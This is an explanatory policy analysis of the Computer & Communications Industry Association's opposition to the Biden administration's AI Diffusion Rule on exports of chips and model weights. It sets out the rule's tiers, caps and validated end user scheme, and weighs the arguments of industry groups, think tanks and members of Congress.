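# CCIA's opposition to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule

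## What the AI Diffusion Rule required, and who CCIA represents

The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation issued in January 2025, would have controlled exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group of large technology companies, opposed it. CCIA joined four other trade associations in a letter against the rule in December 2024 and issued its own statement the day the rule came out. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the government formally removed most of it in November 2026.

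An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before certain goods leave the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on advanced chips. These controls also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and chips that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022 and added other countries of concern a year later. The AI Diffusion Rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), extended the licence requirement to every country.

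BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump took office, and published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 15 January. It was an interim final rule, meaning that it took legal effect on release and BIS invited public comments afterwards. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and public comments were due the same day. Some of the security requirements for data centres would have applied from 15 January 2026.

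### Three groups of countries

BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The worldwide requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a high enough performance density. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip in AI data centres at the time, has a TPP of about 15,800.

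The requirement's effect depended on the buyer's country. It changed little for 18 close allies. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose them because their governments had measures to prevent technology from being diverted and their firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company based in one of these countries could buy chips without a licence after certifying, among other things, that it would not pass them on to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

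The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept the existing strict controls on this group. The controls depended on a buyer's headquarters as well as its location, so a Chinese company could not avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in Paris.

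Every other country fell into the middle tier, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For these countries, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the chips it had licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Its policy was to refuse applications beyond that cap.

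The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, part of the export regulations, set the cap at 790 million TPP for the total stock of chips across 2025 to 2027, with no new allowance each year. One passage of the rule's preamble refers to totalling the chips licensed in a calendar year, but the binding text counts cumulatively from 2025. Chips exported before 2025 did not count. BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100 per cent if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips, but the list BIS created for such countries had no entries when it was published.

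Small orders needed no licence, so they did not count toward the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not raise it by ordering through subsidiaries.

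### Validated end users

The main way past the country cap for a company building a large data centre in the middle tier was to become a validated end user. BIS approves these companies in advance to receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. It had opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, and the new rule split the programme in two.

Universal status was open to companies based in the United States or one of the 18 allies. A single approval let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group. The company could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. A company based in the United States also had to keep at least half of its computing power there.

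National status was open to companies from the middle tier as well. It covered one country at a time, and a company needed a fresh approval for each further country. In place of percentages BIS set a ceiling on the computing power that each company could have installed in each country, rising by the quarter:

| Period | Ceiling per company, per country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
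| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

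These chips did not count against the country cap, and several companies in one country could each reach the ceiling. BIS set the figures so that a company at its ceiling would have a cluster about twelve months, or one generation, behind the one needed to train the most advanced models.

Approval came with heavy conditions, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the amendments in an online archive of AI policy documents, sets out in full. Data centres had to meet the US government's standard for sensitive cloud systems and undergo an outside audit every year. Their server areas could have no windows, and they needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a fifteen-minute response. The company had to rid its supply chain of advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese firms and report its chip holdings to BIS twice a year.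 A holder of national status also had to disclose its customers. It is less clear whether the holder needed an agreement between its government and Washington, because one provision makes such an arrangement a condition of eligibility, while another provides only that the two governments "may" seek assurances first.

### An order for 100,000 chips

A company in a middle-tier country that wanted 100,000 H100s for a data centre at home would need 1.58 billion TPP, at about 15,800 TPP per chip. That is twice the country cap, so BIS could license at most half the order, and only if no other buyer in the country had used any of the allowance. The small-order exception would allow about 1,700 chips a year, so importing all 100,000 that way would take almost 59 years.

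Its government could try to negotiate a higher cap. The full 100 per cent increase would raise the cap to 1.58 billion TPP, exactly the size of the order, so one data centre would use up the country's allowance until the end of 2027.

National validated status offered more room. In the first quarter of 2025, the company could have installed only about 40,000 chips. By the fourth quarter, the ceiling was 1.5825 billion TPP, so close to the order's total that whether it fit would depend on the H100's exact rating. From January 2026, the whole order would fit with about 20,000 chips to spare, and it would use none of the country cap, leaving that for smaller buyers.

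The company could also rent computing capacity. An American cloud provider with universal status might build the data centre instead, but under the 7 per cent limit it would need the equivalent of at least 1.43 million H100s worldwide before it could put 100,000 in that one country. The company could rent capacity in an allied country too, though not to train a model above the threshold for controlled weights. An order of this size was therefore still possible under the rule, but the buyer, its government or its cloud provider had to satisfy the US government first. That was a large change for countries whose companies had previously needed no licence.

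### The control on model weights

The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and can more easily remove its developer's safeguards. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. It considered training compute a reasonable proxy for capability, and chose this threshold partly because weaker models were already stored around the world and a new rule could not control them.

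The rule exempted models with published weights. BIS judged that their benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with that much compute. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, reasoning that no one would have a motive to steal them. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. The rule also covered weights produced abroad if their developers had trained them on chips subject to US export rules.

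For companies based outside the United States and the allied countries, BIS would presume that a licence should be denied. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could receive controlled weights without a licence, and could store them in a middle-tier country if the facility met the security requirements. The rule placed no new restrictions on ordinary use of a model over the internet.

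### Why BIS thought the controls necessary

Much of the official case concerned diversion, in which controlled goods reach buyers the controls are meant to exclude. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS examine risky sales anywhere and see where the chips went. The danger was greater with model weights, because a thief can copy them and instantly send them anywhere, and a leak may be impossible to reverse.

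BIS also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in the United States and in countries where it saw little risk of theft or misuse. It had based its earlier controls on the view that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military, whereas this rule addressed large build-ups of chips in countries that were not adversaries. BIS expected future models to make it easier to develop biological and chemical weapons and to mount cyberattacks. It argued that spreading the models in stages would give governments time to understand each generation before the next reached the rest of the world.

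BIS acknowledged a tension between these restrictions and American technological leadership, which the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute under which it acted, treats as part of national security. It accepted that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad to keep that lead. To address this, it created the exceptions and validated statuses described above, which it expected to leave trade in chips and models "largely unimpeded".

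### CCIA and its members

CCIA's members had a direct stake in whether that expectation was right. The chief executives of seven technology companies founded the association's forerunner in 1972. CCIA describes itself as a not-for-profit organization that promotes open markets, open systems and open networks, and it has offices in Washington, Brussels and the United Kingdom. It says its members together employ more than 1.6 million people and spend more than $100 billion on research.

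CCIA's members in early 2025 included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. Amazon and Google were the most obviously exposed to the rule because both rent out cloud computing power from data centres around the world. Both also design AI chips, which at the time they offered to customers mainly as rented capacity. Meta builds large data centres for its own models and services.

The rule mainly threatened cloud companies' freedom to decide where to build. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed at most 250,000 of them outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 70,000 in any one middle-tier country, such as India. A company without universal status would have needed a licence for each shipment to a middle-tier country. Each licence would have been tied to a purchase order and generally valid for one year instead of the usual four. CCIA (2025) therefore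 singled out the requirements on American cloud providers and data centres, and warned that the effects would spread to industries that depend on them, from drug development to gaming.

Yet the same provisions gave American cloud companies an advantage over some competitors. A cloud company based in India or the Emirates could not obtain universal status, so it would have had to seek approval country by country and stay under the quarterly ceilings. Its customers might well have turned to Amazon or Google instead. Companies that sell chips outright had no such advantage. If the country cap had blocked a sale, they would have lost the revenue unless a buyer elsewhere took the chips.

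## What CCIA said, and who said it with them

CCIA first objected to the rule before BIS had released it. On 20 December 2024, after press reports had described a draft, CCIA and four other trade associations wrote to President Biden's chief of staff, Jeffrey Zients, and his national security advisor, Jake Sullivan.

### The coalition letter

CCIA's partners were TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). SIA represents chip makers, while ITI's members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which are among the chip makers' largest customers. The coalition did not mention the validated end user programme, on which the interests of chip makers and these customers differ.

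The strongest warnings CCIA signed are in this letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). The associations wrote that the framework "would cede the market for important global digital infrastructure to U.S. adversaries". They expected strict country caps to speed up the development of rival technology and so weaken American dominance in AI and semiconductors. They also thought restricting supply risked alienating partners and holding back growth in emerging economies. They warned that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East might conclude that Washington was blocking their technological progress and turn to other suppliers, including companies linked to the Chinese state.

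The associations also doubted that the system could work. To comply with the caps, they argued, exporters would have to add up sales worldwide, including those of foreign competitors. (In the rule it issued about three weeks later, BIS took on the counting itself.) They thought untested and sometimes unclear licensing requirements would lead American companies to delay or abandon expansion in many parts of the world. And they did not believe BIS had the resources to run a global licensing regime.

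Finally, the associations said that BIS had not meaningfully consulted industry. They also understood that officials had classed the rule as "not economically significant", and replied that the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold above which the public must be consulted. That comparison is loose, because the threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy, not the size of the industry it regulates.

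The coalition asked the administration to reconsider and to follow the standard rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a proposal and takes comments before issuing a binding rule. The coalition accepted that export controls had a role in keeping technology out of the wrong hands, but did not propose different controls.

### CCIA's own statement

When BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, CCIA responded in its own name and more guardedly. Jonathan McHale, its vice president for digital trade, began by conceding that exports of advanced technologies, particularly to adversary nations, "raise legitimate national security issues". He objected that the rule reached well beyond those nations, to products and services widely used by allies and partners.

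The central prediction was also weaker. In December the associations had written that the framework "would" cede the market to adversaries. McHale said that making American products hard to deploy "may incentivize adversaries and other competitors to fill the gap", and that this could unintentionally harm national security. Elsewhere in the statement, CCIA wrote that the rule would "likely" hamper American firms and "could" help the rivals it was meant to constrain. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since it requires only a real chance that rivals would gain, but an official could more easily reply that the risk is worth taking.

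McHale was firmer about procedure. He said BIS had written a complex and highly prescriptive rule without first seeking comment on a proposal, which had prevented any substantive analysis of its effects. He thought rushing it out in the administration's final week did a disservice to policymaking and to the companies affected. He asked the incoming administration "to carefully review both the substance and process" but did not ask it to withdraw the rule.

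Neither document discusses model weights. In December the associations were relying on reports of a draft and may not have known that BIS planned to control weights. The text was public by the time of CCIA's statement, but CCIA described the rule only as a system of caps and licences for advanced semiconductors, with added requirements for cloud providers and data centres. Its arguments about lost chip sales and foreign data centres leave open whether a developer should need a licence to send the weights of a powerful closed model abroad.

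### CCIA's later filings

CCIA returned to export controls in March, when the Trump administration was collecting suggestions for its AI Action Plan, a statement of national AI policy. In a summary of its filing, CCIA (2025) said it recommended "balanced export control and trade policies" that would protect national security "without overly restricting access to foreign markets". Its five other priorities were AI infrastructure, a unified national approach to AI policy, access to data, privacy and open-source development. The summary does not name the AI Diffusion Rule or specify which of the rule's provisions a balanced policy would keep.

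The request fitted a position CCIA had held for years. In October 2020, when the Commerce Department was considering new controls on "foundational technologies", CCIA (2020) warned that they would limit American exports and discourage other countries from adopting American technology. Its president, Matt Schruers, wanted export controls "narrowly tailored" to specific security goals. In December 2025, CCIA (2025) made much the same case, asking for "risk-based" controls and a well-resourced BIS.

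The most direct way to influence the rule was to comment in its docket, BIS-2025-0001. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had logged 67 comments there by mid-May. Searches turn up none from CCIA, but the count doesn't include commenters' names, so CCIA may have filed one. Its members could also speak for themselves. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists Google among the rule's critics, alongside Microsoft and OpenAI.

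### Where the allies' demands differed

Some of CCIA's partners had tried harder to stop the rule before it came out. *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* (Freifeld, Reuters, 2025) describes a letter that ITI sent on 7 January to Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary. In it, Jason Oxman, ITI's chief executive, asked her to publish any such controls only as a proposed rule. SIA made the same request in a statement that week and suggested leaving the matter to Trump as the alternative (*Tech trade bodies caution Biden against implementing AI chip gatekeeping rule*, Data Center Dynamics, 2025).

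On 13 January, ITI and SIA signed a letter to Biden with the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), the Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council and SEMI, which represents suppliers to chip factories. CCIA, TechNet and SIIA did not sign. In the letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), the six groups asked the president to order an immediate stop to last-minute regulations written without industry's involvement. BIS had already released the AI Diffusion Rule that day, so a stop could only have affected later rules. The signatories expected one on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors rely on. Such a rule would matter more to chip makers and their suppliers than to cloud companies, which may be why CCIA did not join them.

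The six organisations called the rush an "unprecedented abandonment" of regulatory norms. CCIA had made a similar complaint about procedure in calmer language. With a week of Biden's term left, its request that the next administration review the rule was more realistic. NFTC took a similar position when speaking on its own. Jeannette Chu, its vice president for national security policy, supported the rule's security aims, objected to how BIS had written it, and offered to help the new administration "refine and improve" the controls.

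#### Chip makers

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was blunter. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), SIA president John Neuffer warned of lasting damage to the American economy from "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Three months later, SIA (2025) filed an eleven-page comment in the docket, calling for a "significant rethink". It filed a month early to give the Trump administration time to act before companies had to comply.

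Much of the comment concerned the caps. BIS had given India and Luxembourg the same allowance, although their populations and computing needs differ vastly. SIA expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, to secure a share of a country's allowance and keep competitors out. One large cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance. BIS had also not exempted some one-for-one replacements of failed chips, so these would count against a cap without adding computing power.

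A separate BIS rule, published the day after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register, made the counting problem worse. It created a presumption that certain advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut chips, were for data-centre processors. SIA argued that BIS would then count the same computing power again each time the material moved to another country for the next stage of production. In its example, 0.9 million TPP of actual capacity would be counted as 2.7 million. A country that packages chips for the rest of the world might therefore reach its cap without gaining any data centres.

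SIA wanted BIS to replace the new country tiers with country groups already in the export regulations, and complained that the middle tier contained "more than twenty NATO allies". The correct number is 19, since NATO's 32 members include the United States and 12 of the 18 favoured countries, but the objection still holds.

CCIA could have endorsed most of this, but the two associations had opposite concerns about the validated end user programme. CCIA had complained in January of "stringent requirements" on American cloud providers. SIA thought universal status appeared designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies at the expense of smaller ones. Amazon and Google, both CCIA members, were obvious candidates for that oligopoly. Chip makers have reason to prefer many competing buyers to a few large ones that can bargain down prices. SIA also pointed out that companies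 can use AI computing power without having any chips, and that chip makers cannot control this. It did not name the cloud, but renting capacity is the clearest example, and new controls on renting would fall on CCIA's members.

#### TechNet

TechNet had signed the December letter, but by March it wanted to keep parts of the rule. TechNet (2025) wrote to Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, that the rule "could be improved". It asked him to go ahead with the licence exceptions for allied buyers and for chip manufacturing, the more flexible treatment of small purchases, and controls set by country instead of by end use. CCIA had asked for a review without saying which provisions should be kept.

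TechNet still opposed the caps and believed they would push middle-tier countries towards other suppliers. It proposed enhanced security agreements between governments, which under the rule could at most double a country's cap. It also wanted clear security standards to replace the computing power thresholds, which it considered arbitrary. TechNet was more hawkish on China than CCIA, and suggested following the first Trump administration's sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

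TechNet raised one subject that CCIA had not, asking the government to "remove the regulatory distinction between open and closed source models". The government could do that by exempting closed models from the licence requirement on weights or by extending the requirement to open ones. TechNet did not specify which it meant, but the first reading fits the rest of its letter better.

#### Members of Congress

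In April seven Republican senators, led by Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, went further than CCIA had. The Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes their letter as a call for reform, but the senators urged Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before the compliance date of 15 May. They argued that buyers in the middle tier would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes or build technology beyond the reach of American controls. They objected especially to the treatment of Israel. They overstated their case when they wrote that only the 18 favoured countries would have access to American technology, since they went on to describe how the others could buy it within limits.

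Two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 30 April, asking him to withdraw the rule or fundamentally restructure it (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). They feared a repeat of 5G, the mobile-network technology in which they believed the United States had lost its lead. They also argued that revenue from foreign chip sales pays for developing the next generation of chips.

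Other Republicans had backed the framework. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Raimondo on 2 January to support it. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025) called for strict limits on business with companies tied to the party. The industry's warning that the rule would help China had therefore not persuaded two of the members of Congress most concerned with China.

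#### European industry

DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels association representing more than 45,000 businesses, objected on behalf of customers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 member states were among the 18 favoured countries. In its comment of 9 May, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that this split the single market and treated NATO allies unequally. Companies in Poland, Portugal or the Baltic states might be unable to build clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, while competitors in Germany faced no such cap.

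CCIA had also complained about the treatment of partners, but mainly because American companies would lose business if those partners were restricted. DIGITALEUROPE wanted access. It urged Washington to abandon the Biden administration's approach and also recommended placing every EU country in the top tier. Top-tier placement would have satisfied many of its members even if the tiers had survived, but it would have done much less for an American cloud company that wanted to build in India or the Gulf.

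## Do CCIA's arguments hold?

CCIA and its allies argued that the caps would cede foreign markets to Chinese suppliers and alienate partners, that BIS could not enforce them, and that BIS had not consulted the public. Only the last complaint is about something that had already happened. The rest are predictions that nobody could test, because the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply. Most of the evidence is therefore forecasts from early 2025, some of them by companies with money at stake.

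### Could Chinese suppliers have filled the gap?

CCIA's warning about lost markets holds only if the caps would have left real demand unmet and Chinese companies could have met it. The harm to the United States from lost sales would also have to outweigh the security gained from the controls.

The caps would have been tight in some countries. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that a full country cap of chips would cost roughly $1.25 billion. BIS measured the cap in computing power, so it would have covered fewer chips as they improved. It allowed about 50,000 H100s, but only 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. At 72 chips and 130 kilowatts per rack, that many GB300s would fill about 24 megawatts of data centre capacity. Malaysia was on course to have about 3,500 megawatts by 2027,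 nearly half of it designed for Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Validated end users could still have filled much of that space, since their chips did not count towards the cap. CSIS expected that Malaysian owners who had loans to repay would lease their buildings to cloud companies that already had approval. In that case, much of the unmet demand would have gone to CCIA members such as Amazon and Google. But validated end users also faced a 7 per cent limit for any single country, which Oracle would probably have exceeded with its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia.

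Some of the demand also came from Chinese companies. CSIS expected ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027, about 18 per cent of the country's total. BIS would have considered losing some of that business a success.

#### Huawei's output

Huawei probably could not have supplied the remaining demand in 2025. CSIS cited a projection by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of that year. SemiAnalysis expected American companies to install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone, most of them far more powerful than Huawei's.

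China might still have had enough chips to export. Based on its published speed, an Ascend 910C has about four-fifths of the computing power of an H100, so about 63,000 of them would match one country's cap. Supplying that many to each of ten countries would have taken about a third of the projected output. But China would have had to divert the chips from its own AI companies, and CSIS expected it to put domestic needs first.

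Chinese companies were still eager to buy American chips. Anthropic, an American AI developer, noted in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that these companies had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20s, worth $16 billion, before Washington restricted sales. Nvidia had weakened the H20 to comply with earlier export limits. Orders that large suggest that Huawei had few good chips to spare, although Nvidia's better software may also explain them.

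Anthropic added that the 910C did only half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and that only a fifth of the 910Bs produced were free of defects. But it conceded that Huawei's complete systems could match or exceed Nvidia's on paper. A buyer with cheap electricity, such as a Gulf state, might have accepted the extra power use.

Huawei also depended partly on a foreign factory. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cited reports that the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC had made enough silicon for a million of Huawei's 910Cs despite sanctions. If Washington closed off that source, Huawei would have to replace it with chips made in China.

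In the letter that SIIA published, though, the coalition was warning about rival technology beyond 2025, and the caps were to last until the end of 2027. CSIS thought state funding might eventually make Chinese chips as good as American ones, or nearly as good. A forecast for 2025 cannot show whether the caps would have sped this up.

Later US policy makes the prediction even harder to judge. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls and lead to criminal penalties, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. That gave foreign buyers a reason to avoid Huawei even without the caps. In January 2026, BIS began to consider some chip sales to China case by case (BIS, 2026). If Chinese companies can buy more from Nvidia, Huawei may have more chips to sell abroad.

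#### Losing the market for models

China may have had more to gain from software than from hardware. CSIS pointed out that countries short of chips could build on free Chinese models, such as those from the AI company DeepSeek, without buying any Chinese hardware. The American lead in chips would not have prevented that.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS that American developers need customers worldwide for the revenue and usage data that support their research. But the AI Diffusion Rule still let foreigners use American models over the internet, so most of that revenue was not directly at risk. The danger was that a shortage of local computing power would make American services slower or more expensive than Chinese ones.

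### What the caps might have gained

Lost sales matter less when a manufacturer can sell every chip it makes. Anthropic argued that chips and power-grid equipment were too scarce for companies to build freely both in the United States and abroad. While the shortage lasted, American manufacturers could probably have sold the chips that BIS kept out of Malaysia to other buyers and lost little revenue. They could still have lost customers for good, because a company turned away in 2025 might not come back after the shortage ended.

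Anthropic had its own reason to favour the caps, since it competed for the same scarce chips and limits on foreign buyers would have left more for American developers. But Amazon and Google were also investors in Anthropic, so the commercial interests of the two sides overlapped.

#### Smuggling

Like BIS, Anthropic argued that a worldwide licence requirement would help stop diversion to China. Some of its examples are weak. In one, smugglers sent 53,000 chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million, or about $226 each. An H100 cost roughly $25,000, so these cannot have been leading AI chips. South Korea was also one of the 18 allies that the rule barely restricted. In another, a woman hid processors under a false pregnancy bump, but they were ordinary Intel chips for personal computers.

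A case in Singapore is more relevant. According to Anthropic, prosecutors there alleged that local firms ran a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Singapore was in the rule's middle tier, so a single order of that size would have needed a licence unless the buyer was a validated end user.

Smugglers might still have used the exception for small orders, which allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s a year, worth some $40 million. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warned that people could make repeated purchases just under the limit. Because the limit applied to a buyer's total for the year, a smuggler would have needed several apparently unrelated companies, though ten would have been enough to match the Singapore case.

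Anthropic therefore asked BIS to lower the limit. It also wanted BIS to let middle-tier countries earn larger allowances by signing agreements against smuggling. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have had to sign one before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have had to align their export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and remote access to the chips from within China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

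Anthropic opposed any delay while the government made changes, because it believed Chinese companies were stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline. Its figures covered chips and chip-making machines that China had imported directly before earlier restrictions. They show that Chinese companies buy early when they expect a ban, but not how much they were buying through middle-tier countries in early 2025.

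IAPS shared Anthropic's concern about smuggling but was less committed to keeping the rule. It wanted a "strong, streamlined successor" and accepted that overly broad controls could harm legitimate trade and strain relations with other countries. It proposed that importing countries, including allies, should either enforce American controls or face strict limits on what they could buy.

IAPS argued that controls work, noting that only three of the 29 known models trained on the scale of GPT-4 were Chinese. Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had called the embargo on advanced chips his company's main constraint. This is good evidence for restricting sales to China, but it doesn't show how much a cap on Poland or India would have added. A licence requirement without caps would have let BIS examine suspicious orders in those countries.

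#### Keeping data centres at home

Anthropic also backed BIS's aim of keeping the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. It feared that foreign subsidies and cheap energy would otherwise draw them abroad, as had happened with chip factories. The American share of world chip production had fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent. Anthropic thought that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centres for some of its computing.

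Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, raised the same concern in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published in July, after the administration had abandoned the rule. They asked that its replacement encourage companies to keep most of the computing power for training frontier models in the United States. They also wanted strict security requirements for overseas data centres. But they agreed with the industry that the old rule was "overly complicated and burdensome".

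There was little sign in early 2025 that the move abroad had begun. CSIS reported that the United States had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity. North America's planned capacity through 2027 was about four times that of Asia and the Pacific, and about four times that of Europe and the Middle East combined. The case for the caps therefore relied on predictions, as did the industry's case against them.

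### Would partners have turned to China?

The rule did cause resentment. DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels business association, complained that it split the European single market. In May 2025, BIS itself cited harm to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the research firm Kharon. By then BIS was defending its decision to drop the rule, so it had reason to stress the damage. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to be bitter, especially because they had supported American security policy since Russia invaded Ukraine.

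Although some countries resented the rule, neither CCIA nor the coalition named one that had switched to a supplier such as Huawei because of it. The caps were never enforced, so no government had to choose between waiting for American chips and buying Chinese ones.

The rule also gave companies a reason to move away from China, since validated end users had to give up certain Chinese equipment. CSIS thought this would draw middle-tier countries towards American cloud companies, and that the cost of moving data and rewriting software would later make it hard to switch to Huawei.

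The rule also did not hurt every middle-tier country. The associations had said the Middle East might turn to China, but buyers in parts of the region already needed a licence for any advanced chip. The rule gave them new ways to buy, including the exception for small orders. CSIS expected the United Arab Emirates to welcome the clarity. Malaysia and India, which had previously faced no such restrictions, had much more to lose.

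CSIS doubted that unhappy countries would simply join China's side. It thought they would accept the American terms in public while reducing their dependence on both powers. They might pool computing power with their neighbours, develop simpler chips for particular industries or rely more on open models. It is plausible that American influence would decline this way, though more slowly than the coalition described. But this is only a forecast, and CSIS was wrong to think that Trump would probably keep and expand the rule.

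### Could BIS have enforced the caps?

The final text, which AGORA reproduces, made BIS responsible for adding up worldwide sales, whereas the coalition had claimed that exporters would have to do it. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* included an online dashboard where companies could see how much of each country's allowance remained. CCIA did not repeat the claim in its January statement, which came after the text was public.

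The exception for small orders still had a smaller version of the problem, because no seller could see what the others had shipped to the same buyer. Sellers could rely on the buyer's certificate that it was within the limit, but BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) gave them up to 30 days after shipping to send the certificate to BIS. A dishonest buyer might therefore have received the chips before BIS could check its claim.

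The associations had a stronger argument when they doubted that BIS had the resources to run a worldwide licensing system. They gave no figures for its staff or workload, but the rule's supporters shared the concern. Anthropic asked for more funding for BIS and said smugglers were exploiting the limited capacity of American agencies. IAPS wrote of "persistent enforcement failures" under the existing controls.

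Yet weak enforcement can also be an argument for caps. CSIS interpreted the caps as an admission that BIS could not track every chip. They would leave fewer chips to smuggle in countries where the risk of smuggling was high. IAPS suggested technology that verifies a chip's location, which could reduce the need for inspections.

CSIS also believed that the rule's exceptions would reduce the licensing workload and free staff for enforcement. That seems optimistic, because BIS would have had to license larger sales to countries that had previously needed no licence, and check whether validated end users met 19 requirements.

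### Did BIS have to consult the public first?

CCIA was right that BIS issued the rule without a formal comment period, but BIS had no legal duty to hold one. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires federal agencies to take comments on a proposed rule before issuing it (5 U.S.C. § 553). Export controls are exempt from that requirement and from the Act's provisions on judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821), which made the rule much harder to challenge in court.

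The same section does require the president to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before amending the export regulations. The coalition sent copies of its December letter to both.

The associations' argument about the rule's economic classification was legally weaker. The $200 million threshold they cited comes from Executive Order 14094, which President Biden issued in 2023 to change how the White House reviews regulations. An agency whose rule exceeds the threshold must give the White House a fuller analysis of costs and benefits, but the duty to take public comments comes from the Administrative Procedure Act.

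The reported classification was still questionable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had labelled the rule "significant", but that broader category also includes rules that raise new policy questions. At $25,000 each, 8,000 H100s would cost $200 million, and 8,000 is less than a sixth of one country's cap. BIS could have replied that manufacturers would sell the chips elsewhere, but a full economic analysis would have tested that kind of claim.

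The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed 120 days for comments after publishing the rule. It said it had delayed compliance so that companies could study the rule and comment before they had to follow it. CCIA therefore went too far in saying that the lack of an earlier comment period had ruled out substantive analysis, since the Semiconductor Industry Association filed eleven pages of such analysis in April. But the public has less influence when it comments on a finished rule than on a proposal, because the agency has already made its decisions.

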